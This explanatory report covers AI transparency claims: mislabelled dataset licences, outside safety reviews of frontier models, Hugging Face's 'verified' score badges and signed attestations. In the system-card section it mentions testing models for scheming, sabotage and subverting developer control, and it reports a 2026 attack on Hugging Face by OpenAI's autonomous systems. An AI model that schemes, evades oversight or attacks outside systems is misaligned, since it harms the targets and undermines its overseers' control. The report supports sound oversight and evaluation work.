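Outsiders can rarely check a claim about a bias test, but they can check licences more easily because these are public texts that a person or a program can look for. A tag such as "MIT" or "Apache-2.0" implies that the rights holder has allowed anyone to use, change and share the work, including for profit. Other licences forbid commercial use or require people to release adapted versions under the same terms (a "share-alike" condition).

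*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023) was the first large comparison of licence tags with the licences that dataset authors had chosen. It covered 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections, most of them used to train chatbots to follow instructions. Annotators searched each dataset's paper, code repository and web pages for its authors' licence, then sorted the licences into four categories: commercial use allowed, non-commercial only, academic only, and unspecified. For 66% of the datasets, the category on Hugging Face differed from the annotators'.

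Most of these mismatches were gaps rather than false statements. According to the counts in the paper, about three-quarters were datasets with no licence on Hugging Face even though the annotators had found one elsewhere. The results are more worrying for the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use:

| What the annotators found | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 | 38% |
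| No licence for the data | 164 | 35% |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 122 | 26% |

The annotators confirmed fewer than four in ten of the tags that would matter most to a company. Longpre and colleagues think a common cause was that uploaders mistook the licence on a dataset's accompanying code for a licence on the data.

The percentages may not hold for Hugging Face as a whole. Five of the 44 collections supplied 92% of the datasets, so a few uploaders' habits could have strongly affected the results. The audit also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence because they forbid using its models' output to build competing models. Lawyers disagree about whether those terms bind people who did not generate the output themselves.

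### Looking for the licence text

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 still require anyone who passes on a copy to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice, which names the owner. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) used a program to look for both.

The study began with 124,278 supply chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and a GitHub application that uses the model. In 28,724 of these chains, all three components had one of three common permissive licences. The program counted the licence text as present if it found at least 90% of the standard wording.

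| | Number checked | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Of the datasets with a permissive licence tag, 96.5% lacked the licence text. The search covered only files with likely names, such as LICENSE or README, so it could have missed text elsewhere. But when Jewitt and colleagues compared this method with full scans of 1,089 repositories, it missed the licences entirely in only 6.4% of them, too few to explain the result.

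Next, they took the few datasets and models that had both the text and a notice, and checked whether the models and applications built from them kept the notice. Of 58 links from such a dataset to a model, 16 (27.59%) preserved the dataset's notice, though with so few links, the true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 41%. Of 2,104 links from such a model to an application, 121 (5.75%) preserved the model's notice.

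The figure for applications is hard to interpret. Jewitt and colleagues identified applications by searching for code that loads a model, but such code often downloads the model from Hugging Face when the program runs. A developer who shares only that code has arguably not passed on a copy of the model, so the licence may not require a notice.

A missing licence file also doesn't show that the uploader didn't mean what the tag says. Somebody who tags a dataset "MIT" probably wants to let others use it. Jewitt and colleagues note that their audit captures how a licence appears to users, not what the uploader intended, and that they are not lawyers. But without the file, users don't have the licence terms, and often nobody is named as the owner, so it is hard to tell whether the person who chose the tag had the right to grant permission.

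A licence file does not prove that the licence tag is true. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label although the books' owners had not agreed to that licence. Adding the full MIT text and somebody's name would have been enough to pass the automated check. Pressure from a Danish group that represents rights holders led to the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

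### One tag from dataset to application

*Don't Trust the Label* follows the tag on all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that programs use to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings:

1. **The datasets.** The model's page lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared licence, which by default leaves all rights with their creators. Three have share-alike terms.
2. **The model.** Its publisher tagged it "Apache-2.0", a permissive licence. The tag gives no hint of the missing licences or the share-alike terms. The audit in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* also found that the model's repository lacked the full Apache text.
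3. **The applications.** On GitHub, 1,656 applications use the model. A developer who reads only its tag would reasonably conclude that there are no restrictions to worry about.

Whether the Apache tag is wrong depends on whether a trained model legally counts as a copy or adaptation of its training data, which is unsettled. If it does, the publisher has offered permissions it had no right to give. If it doesn't, the publisher may be free to license the model on any terms. Either way, anyone judging the risk needs to know about the twelve datasets, which the tag doesn't list.

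Licence information is often missing on Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from datasets to models to applications and found that 62.3% included at least one component with no declared licence. Where the dataset had no declared licence, the model trained on it had one in 88.8% of chains. ImageNet, the photograph collection whose labels Northcutt and colleagues audited, has no declared licence on Hugging Face, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it do. The researchers counted vague tags such as "other" as undeclared, so some of these datasets may have terms that the researchers could not identify.

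Jewitt, Li and colleagues also compared how often each type of licence survived from the dataset to the application. Permissive licences did so in 95.1% of chains, and share-alike licences in only 4.7%. Developers may simply prefer permissive licences for their own code, rather than respecting one kind of dataset licence and stripping out the other. The team's 2025 paper, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 91.1% of application licences in such chains were permissive. If developers chose a licence without looking at the datasets, permissive licences would still seem to survive about nine times out of ten.

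On this reading, developers mostly don't pass licence tags down the chain, and each picks a new one. An application's licence may accurately describe the developer's own code, but it misleads readers who take it to cover everything inside the application.

The consequences are most serious when the original licence restricts use. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a type of licence that typically bans uses such as surveillance or automated medical decisions. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 did not have that type of licence. Someone who adapts one of those applications might never learn of the restrictions.

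These studies cover only models whose developers disclosed their training data. Just 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 listed any training datasets in their tags. Nobody can trace licences this way for the others. The disclosed models may differ from the rest, since a developer who lists datasets may also be more careful about licences.

### Why GitHub projects do better

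In the February 2026 audit, 74.2% of GitHub applications had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models on Hugging Face. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers identified licences. They used tags for datasets and models but the files themselves for applications, so an application with no licence file was unlikely to be included, while a dataset with only a tag was included.

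It is fairer to compare all the chains, whatever their licences. About 60% of applications in them had a licence file, compared with 3.5% of datasets and 6.6% of models, which is a smaller gap but still a very large one.

Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the designs of GitHub and Hugging Face explain the difference. GitHub shows a project as a list of files, and programmers expect to see one called LICENSE near the top. Hugging Face gives more prominence to the card and its tags. Among the permissively tagged datasets, 97% had their licence information in the README and only 3% in a separate licence file. Jewitt and colleagues report that Hugging Face's policy calls for a licence file but the site doesn't enforce this.

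Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the results for large organisations support it. Of 462 permissively tagged datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 did, and only one of Microsoft's 58 did. Both companies have lawyers and long experience with open-source software, so ignorance of the rules is unlikely to be the reason. Comparing the same companies' releases on both sites would be a good test.

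Software developers also have more reason to get licences right, because many companies use tools to scan the components of their software for missing or conflicting licences. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, no existing tool does this automatically for the whole chain from dataset to application, so a missing licence on a dataset rarely causes its publisher any trouble.

Hugging Face could refuse to display an "MIT" tag unless the repository contained the MIT text and a copyright notice. Software that can scan for these already exists. This would fix the problem of missing licence texts and notices, but it would not stop someone from attaching a valid licence to material they don't own.

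Catching conflicts with the training data would also require checking the datasets' licences. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* presents a prototype that compares the licences along a chain and suggests compatible ones. It found at least one workable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. But the prototype can check training data only when the developer has listed it, and it relies on the datasets' licence tags, which Longpre and colleagues found to be missing or wrong in most cases.

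## Safety review statements in AI companies' system cards

Model cards on Hugging Face often contain little or nothing about safety tests. The leading AI companies write far more in their system cards, the long reports on tests and safeguards that they publish with each major model. A system card may also describe tests by outside groups, but the company decides which tests to describe and usually who runs them.

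Readers will probably take a statement about outside testing to mean that the testers could examine whatever they needed to, and that the company would have held the model back if they had found a serious problem. The statement can be accurate even if neither was true.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol), from July 2026, for example, for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Apollo's *Scheming research* page lists the assessment, so a reader can confirm from a source other than OpenAI that it took place. It is much harder to find out what result would have delayed the release. OpenAI describes outside tests as a supplement to the evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, so Apollo's findings are extra evidence for a decision that OpenAI makes.

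The timing of such tests also limits what they can find. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which arose much earlier in development. Companies may use a model internally long before they release it. The risk also depends on their monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover.

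### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which set out its case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The February 2026 report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

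The evidence included a staff survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary, and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR published the review in May 2026, too late to stop the release, though the review could still improve the report.

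Public statements about safety reviews can leave out a lot. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 report, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had access to a private version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's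 indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader could easily have thought the company was well below two, and nobody outside the company could have corrected that impression without seeing the private version.

One Anthropic risk report also includes a review by the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, which could read internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model with that much access may well find mistakes that people missed, but it is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer because Anthropic trained it and it may share the company's mistaken assumptions.

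### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic used to have more control over what METR published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a veto makes favourable reviews less informative, because readers can't tell whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one.

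In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff what it calls "employee-like access". The six team members can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions, though these are supposed to be narrow.

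Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some information private: malicious actors could use it, and some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to let evaluators see this information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's next major report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help competing developers move faster.

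That is a serious reason, especially in a report about how quickly AI is speeding up AI research. But the redactions leave readers with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence behind them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These measures prevent readers from mistaking a heavily redacted report for a complete one, but don't let them check the conclusions.

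Reviews don't always require such heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The report covered the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, and information about that is probably less useful to competitors than details of how a company speeds up its research.

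Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account and argues that it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggests that METR would probably fail the independence rules for financial auditors.

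METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence in public is some reassurance about its independence. The objection that it lacks authority is harder to answer. METR is there by invitation and does not have the legal powers of a bank supervisor, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Its influence comes mainly from what it can publish and from Anthropic's wish to avoid a damaging report.

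### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get employee-like access there too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a specific task:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
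| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |

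Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of what an assessor can do. Transluce's staff will be able to read models' unedited reasoning, records of earlier tests, and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment for the work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

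Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, and this restriction may matter more. It will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. If Transluce finds a serious problem in that model, it can report the problem to OpenAI but cannot make it public.

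*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let Apollo publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

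Critics objected mainly to the narrow scopes. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees can reveal an assessor's blind spots. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired the month before, called the original promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise".

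OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing its safety claims.

Mowshowitz's view seems about right. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it and the assessors are credible, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's promise. Transluce itself cautions that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. If a future system card describes a model as "independently assessed", readers will need to know which of these tasks the assessor had.

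The programme also gives OpenAI some control over timing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Software companies often ask for the same when outsiders find a security flaw, because early publication can help attackers. But the delay means people may use a model for some time before they learn of the problem.

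### Who can stop a release

All these agreements make it more likely that a review will take place and that the public will hear about it, but they don't necessarily let the reviewer prevent a release. Transluce's published terms don't give it that power. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board.

This committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it said the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. If the committee still has that power, Transluce's work could indirectly stop a release. The public might never learn why, because the decisive findings could concern an internal-only model.

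OpenAI has also introduced required reviews. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must go through one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. These reviews are much closer to enforcement than a test whose results only go into a system card, because the model is supposed to wait for them. The company has begun writing safety cases too.

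OpenAI sets the standard its models must meet in its safety reviews, and could lower it under commercial pressure. Outsiders could judge the reviews better if OpenAI published how many models had failed or been delayed, and what changed before they passed. The reviews also depend on the quality of the evidence, and companies have used coding benchmarks with faulty tests in safety decisions.

Anthropic's own leaders likewise have the power to say no. Its Responsible Scaling Policy gives its executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, a say over major advances in capability, though Anthropic can also change the policy. This arrangement may work well if the people in charge take the risks seriously, but outsiders mostly have to trust that they do.

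### Safety statements and consumer protection law

A false safety statement can break the law even if no law required the company to make it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It asks whether a statement is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. If a company advertises that tests prove a claim, the FTC expects the company to have those tests when it makes the claim.

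This standard fits verification labels well because it depends on what a reasonable person would take the words to mean. A company that described a model as "independently reviewed" when nobody outside had looked at it would clearly risk violating the standard. The case is harder if there was a review but it was narrow. The company could reply that it described the scope somewhere in a long system card, or that ordinary customers don't read system cards and so could not have relied on the statement.

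CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, over possible consumer protection violations. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives and had also demanded it from people at other AI companies.

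The FTC can use a subpoena to compel a company to hand over documents, which METR and Transluce cannot do. An investigator could then compare a public safety statement with the company's internal records, including any that the company had redacted from an outside review. Sending a subpoena doesn't mean that the FTC has found any wrongdoing.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

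The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or a company's compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. So a company that promises a particular safety review in its framework and then skips it risks a fine.

However, SB 53 doesn't require an outside review or give an evaluator the power to block a release. A company that promises less in its framework has less to comply with. Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full information for five years.

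An early dispute depended on the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI had not put in place.

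OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. The complaint is an allegation, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53.

Companies can resolve such ambiguities by rewriting their frameworks. SB 53 allows this, but a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

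## Hugging Face's "verified" badge for test scores

In February 2026 Hugging Face launched a system that gives a test score a "verified" badge only if the score comes with valid proof of the run that produced it. The system relies on the fact that a computer can keep evidence that a particular run produced a score. Claims about safety reviews are harder to settle, because people can disagree about what counts as a review.

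The launch announcement, Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), says that papers, model cards and evaluation sites report different scores for the same models. Under the new system, each score is stored in a small text file in the model's repository. Hugging Face shows the score on the model's page and adds it to a leaderboard on the benchmark's page. Benchmark maintainers supply a second file describing how to run the test, and Hugging Face decides which benchmarks to admit. MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam were among the first admitted.

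Anyone can propose a score for any model by opening a pull request. The score appears before the model's authors have accepted it, but they can remove it by closing the request. Benchmark maintainers can also hide a model from their leaderboard, for instance if they dispute its results.

### One entry, field by field

Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the documentation for the system, has a sample entry for Humanity's Last Exam:

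| Field | Sample value | Meaning | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `id` | `cais/hle` | The benchmark's dataset | Yes |
| `task_id` | `default` | The task within the benchmark | Yes |
| `revision` | a hash | The exact version of the dataset | No |
| `value` | 20.90 | The score | Yes |
| `verifyToken` | a token | Proof that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's service | No |
| `date` | 2025-01-15 | When the evaluation ran | No |
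| `source` | a link, a name and a user | Where the score came from | No |
| `notes` | "no-tools" | Free text about the set-up | No |

An entry can therefore consist of a benchmark, a task and a number that somebody typed in. The number can be unclear because the entry has no field for its scale. The 20.90 must be a percentage, but a second sample entry gives a GPQA score as 0.412, which presumably means 41.2%.

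The optional revision matters because benchmarks change. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam have corrected it since its release, so two models with the same score may have answered slightly different questions. The revision hash, like a digest, identifies one version of the dataset. Without it, a reader can only guess the version from the date, and if the date is missing too, the site uses the time somebody added the file.

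There is also no field for the model's version. If a developer uploads new weights and leaves the old score in place, the visible fields don't show that the score belongs to the earlier weights. A reader would have to compare dates in the repository's history.

### What earns each badge

The site works out the badges from the entry:

- "Verified" requires a valid token, which shows that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face Jobs, the company's service for running programs on its computers, with Inspect AI, an open-source testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute.
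- "Community" means that the score comes from a pull request that is still open.
- "Leaderboard" is a link to the benchmark.
- "Source" is a link to evaluation logs or another outside source.

Only the "verified" badge depends on a check of how the score was produced. The "source" badge requires a link, but the documented rule doesn't require anyone to confirm that the linked page gives the same score.

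The "verified" badge is enforced more strongly than most labels on datasets and models, since an uploader can't get it by writing the word in a file. It protects readers against invented scores and copying mistakes, but only if the token is tied to the particular score, model and test. Otherwise, someone could paste a valid token into an entry with a higher score. *Evaluation Results* describes the token only as "Cryptographic proof of auditable evaluation".

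"Auditable" is a reasonable word for this, but Hugging Face also describes the badge in stronger terms. The launch announcement says verified badges "prove that the results can be reproduced", but one run can't prove that a second would give the same result. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* says the corresponding data field shows whether a result "has been independently verified". The computers are independent of the model's developer, but the badge's rule doesn't require someone else to start the run.

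### What a verified score leaves open

A valid token is good evidence that a certain run gave a certain score, but it is no evidence that the benchmark's answers are right. Experts have disputed many of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and a verified score on the exam still includes credit for matching them. Hugging Face's example of how to download a leaderboard uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which OpenAI found many broken tasks. A score there could have a "verified" badge, on a benchmark with "Verified" in its name, and still depend on faulty tests.

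The grading can be wrong too. In Hugging Face's sample configuration for Humanity's Last Exam, another model, o3-mini, checks each answer against the official one. If o3-mini misgrades an answer, the error becomes part of the score, and the token is still valid.

The badge also doesn't show whether the model was trained on the test questions. Hugging Face acknowledges that the system won't stop developers from training on test sets. Running the test on a trusted computer doesn't help, because any memorised answers are already in the model. Ruling out such training would take a trustworthy record of the training data.

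It is harder to tell whether the settings were fair, because the software that puts questions to a model and grades its answers can change the score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one such program and 48.8 with another. Requiring a single tool and a shared configuration should make verified scores easier to compare, but a shared configuration can still suit some models better than others, for example if the grader rejects one model's usual answer format.

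Batzner and colleagues also show that a genuine run can give a misleading score. They took published results for three models on 14 tests, reran the tests on their own computers and compared the scores question by question. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and they attribute the differences to randomness in the models' output. On a test of reasoning, the published answers from one model, Pythia, were empty and scored zero, but the new run produced text and got a low score above zero. They trace the empty answers to a fault in how the original run served the model, so a token from that run would have confirmed a zero caused by the fault.

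Because a model's score varies randomly between runs, a developer can also run the test several times and submit only the best result. If the standard deviation between runs were 1.5 percentage points (an invented figure), the best of ten runs would be, on average, about 2.3 points above the model's mean score. The token would still be valid, because the badge's rule concerns one run and doesn't require the developer to disclose the other nine.

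### The earlier token

Hugging Face had used a token called `verifyToken` before. In 2022 it introduced a free service called Evaluation on the Hub. *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (von Werra et al., 2022) says the service could evaluate more than 75,000 models on 11,000 datasets "at the click of a button". According to the service's instructions, *Model Evaluator*, a user chose the models and the dataset on a web page. A program checked for waiting jobs every 15 minutes and started those that were ready. The company's bot then proposed adding the scores to the models' repositories.

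Later the bot asked model owners to accept a token as well. Its message, in *Add verifyToken field to evaluation results*, said this would ensure that their results "remain listed as verified". The word "remain" suggests that the site listed results as verified before they had tokens. In one model's history on Hugging Face, the bot's reading-comprehension scores date from July 2022 and the token from 5 December that year. Owners had to act on the request, and not all did. One request, on a Google model, was still open two years later.

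By then the service had closed. Its instructions now begin with a notice that Hugging Face has archived the project, and the last changes date from November 2023. In June 2026 Hugging Face's *Evaluation on the Hub* page showed a "runtime error" for both the evaluator and its leaderboards.

The new token has the same name as the old one but comes from a different process. An old token was meant to show that the automatic evaluator had produced a score, while a new one shows that somebody ran Inspect AI on Hugging Face Jobs. Anyone who finds a `verifyToken` in an old file therefore needs to know when it was issued. Its usefulness also depends on whether Hugging Face still provides a way to check it.

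### A checkmark for the sender

Evaluation Cards, a public site that gathers test results from many sources, also marks some results as verified, but for a different reason. The site belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions. The coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* explains that an organisation earns the mark by submitting results through an account associated with its Hugging Face organisation. The checkmark is meant to show that the numbers "come straight from the source".

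So Hugging Face's badge verifies a run, and EvalEval's checkmark verifies a sender. The same score can easily qualify for one and not the other:

| How the score was produced and submitted | Hugging Face "verified" badge | EvalEval checkmark |
|---|---|---|
| A company tests its own model on its own computers and submits the score through its official account | No | Yes |
| A researcher with no organisation account runs the test with Inspect AI on Hugging Face Jobs and submits the score with its token | Yes | No |

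Confirming the sender helps readers who worry that somebody has misquoted a company or invented a result in its name, but not readers who doubt the company's own testing. Outside evaluators can also get the checkmark, so readers have to look elsewhere on the page to learn whether the sender made the model.

That information is less reliable than the checkmark may suggest. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, acknowledge that the site relies on submitters to report their own relationship to the model. They also found that developers tend to disclose less about the settings than outsiders do. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported on, developers' results included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the run, while outsiders' results included 16.6% of them on average.

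EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a guide to a program that copies results from the coalition's database to Hugging Face, uses both meanings. It offers organisations a "verified checkmark" for using their own account, and a few paragraphs later describes Hugging Face's badge as marking scores that are "independently verified". The copied entries link to the full record but contain no token, so a company's result could have a checkmark on one site but no "verified" badge on the other. A clearer name for the checkmark would be "submitted by" followed by the organisation's name.

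### How many scores are verified

No one appears to have published a count of the scores with Hugging Face's "verified" badge. Neither the company's documentation nor OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026*, which combined the results from 11 benchmarks in March 2026, gives a total. Hugging Face documents a `verified` field for every leaderboard entry, so anyone could write a short program to count the verified scores.

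Many scores can't qualify for the badge, so a low count wouldn't necessarily mean that developers were avoiding the check. By December 2026 benchmark maintainers could choose a testing tool other than Inspect AI, as in Hugging Face's example of a mathematics competition, but *Evaluation Results* still required Inspect AI for the badge. In a discussion called *New Benchmark Dataset*, a Hugging Face employee told the makers of an Estonian test that the system couldn't yet run benchmarks that need custom code. Models without a Hugging Face repository, which include most of the leading companies' closed models, have nowhere to store a score. A useful count would give the share of eligible scores that were verified.

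### The case for showing unverified scores

Hugging Face argues for displaying all available scores with their origin, rather than only verified ones, because people already use scores from papers and model cards, and collecting them in one place makes disagreements easier to see. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the version history also records who added or changed each result and when.

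Cost is another reason. The coalition's database, also called Every Eval Ever, holds more than 200,000 results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs behind them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the more expensive tests of AI agents. They therefore accept incomplete records and mark what is missing. Requiring complete records would exclude nearly everything, since Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results on Evaluation Cards lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run.

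This argument is persuasive as long as readers can compare sources, but they rarely can. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs on Evaluation Cards, only one party had reported a score. Where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. Still, a single unverified score deserves considerable caution, even if it links to its source.

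Openness also requires conflicting scores to stay visible. The coalition's database keeps both LLaMA results, and its maintainers correct or retract errors openly instead of overwriting them. On Hugging Face, a model's authors can close the pull request behind a community score, which removes the score from the model's page. This lets them remove mistakes and vandalism, but also accurate scores that make their model look bad.

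## Signed records for datasets and training runs

Hugging Face's score tokens link a test score to the run that produced it. A dataset or a trained model can have a similar record called an attestation, a signed statement that a program can check before anyone uses the file.

Making and using an attestation takes five steps:

1. **Compute the digest.** A program calculates the file's digest. If a dataset has many files, the program can list their digests and then calculate a digest of the list.
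2. **Write the statement.** A common format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording how people build software. It has a subject (the file and its digest), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself).
3. **Sign it.** The signer's software puts the statement in an envelope with a digital signature. Sigstore, a signing service, ties a short-lived key to an account the signer already has, so nobody has to guard a secret key for years.
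4. **Log it.** Sigstore can record the signature in Rekor, a public log that lets people add entries but not alter them unnoticed.
5. **Check it at a gate.** Before the file goes into use, a program recomputes the digest, verifies the signature and compares the statement with the organisation's rules. It refuses the file if the statement is missing, invalid or breaks a rule.

*Sentry* (2025) describes a system that authenticates datasets and models using the same formats. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that the envelope reveals any edit to the statement but can't stop someone from deleting it. The gate therefore has to treat a missing statement as a failure.

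### A gate for language-model pipelines

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose such a gate for organisations that build on other people's models and datasets. They list six claims about how a developer trained a model and six about its release:

| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| Datasets, with versions or digests and sampling rules | Name, version and digest, with the signer's identity if available |
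| Training code and configuration | File format, excluding formats that can run code when loaded |
| Software dependencies and environment | Whether the files include custom code |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate and random seeds | Results of malware and package scans |
| Type of chip and driver versions | Summary of basic tests |
| Start and end times, with digests of the logs and output | Permissions the model needs, such as network access |

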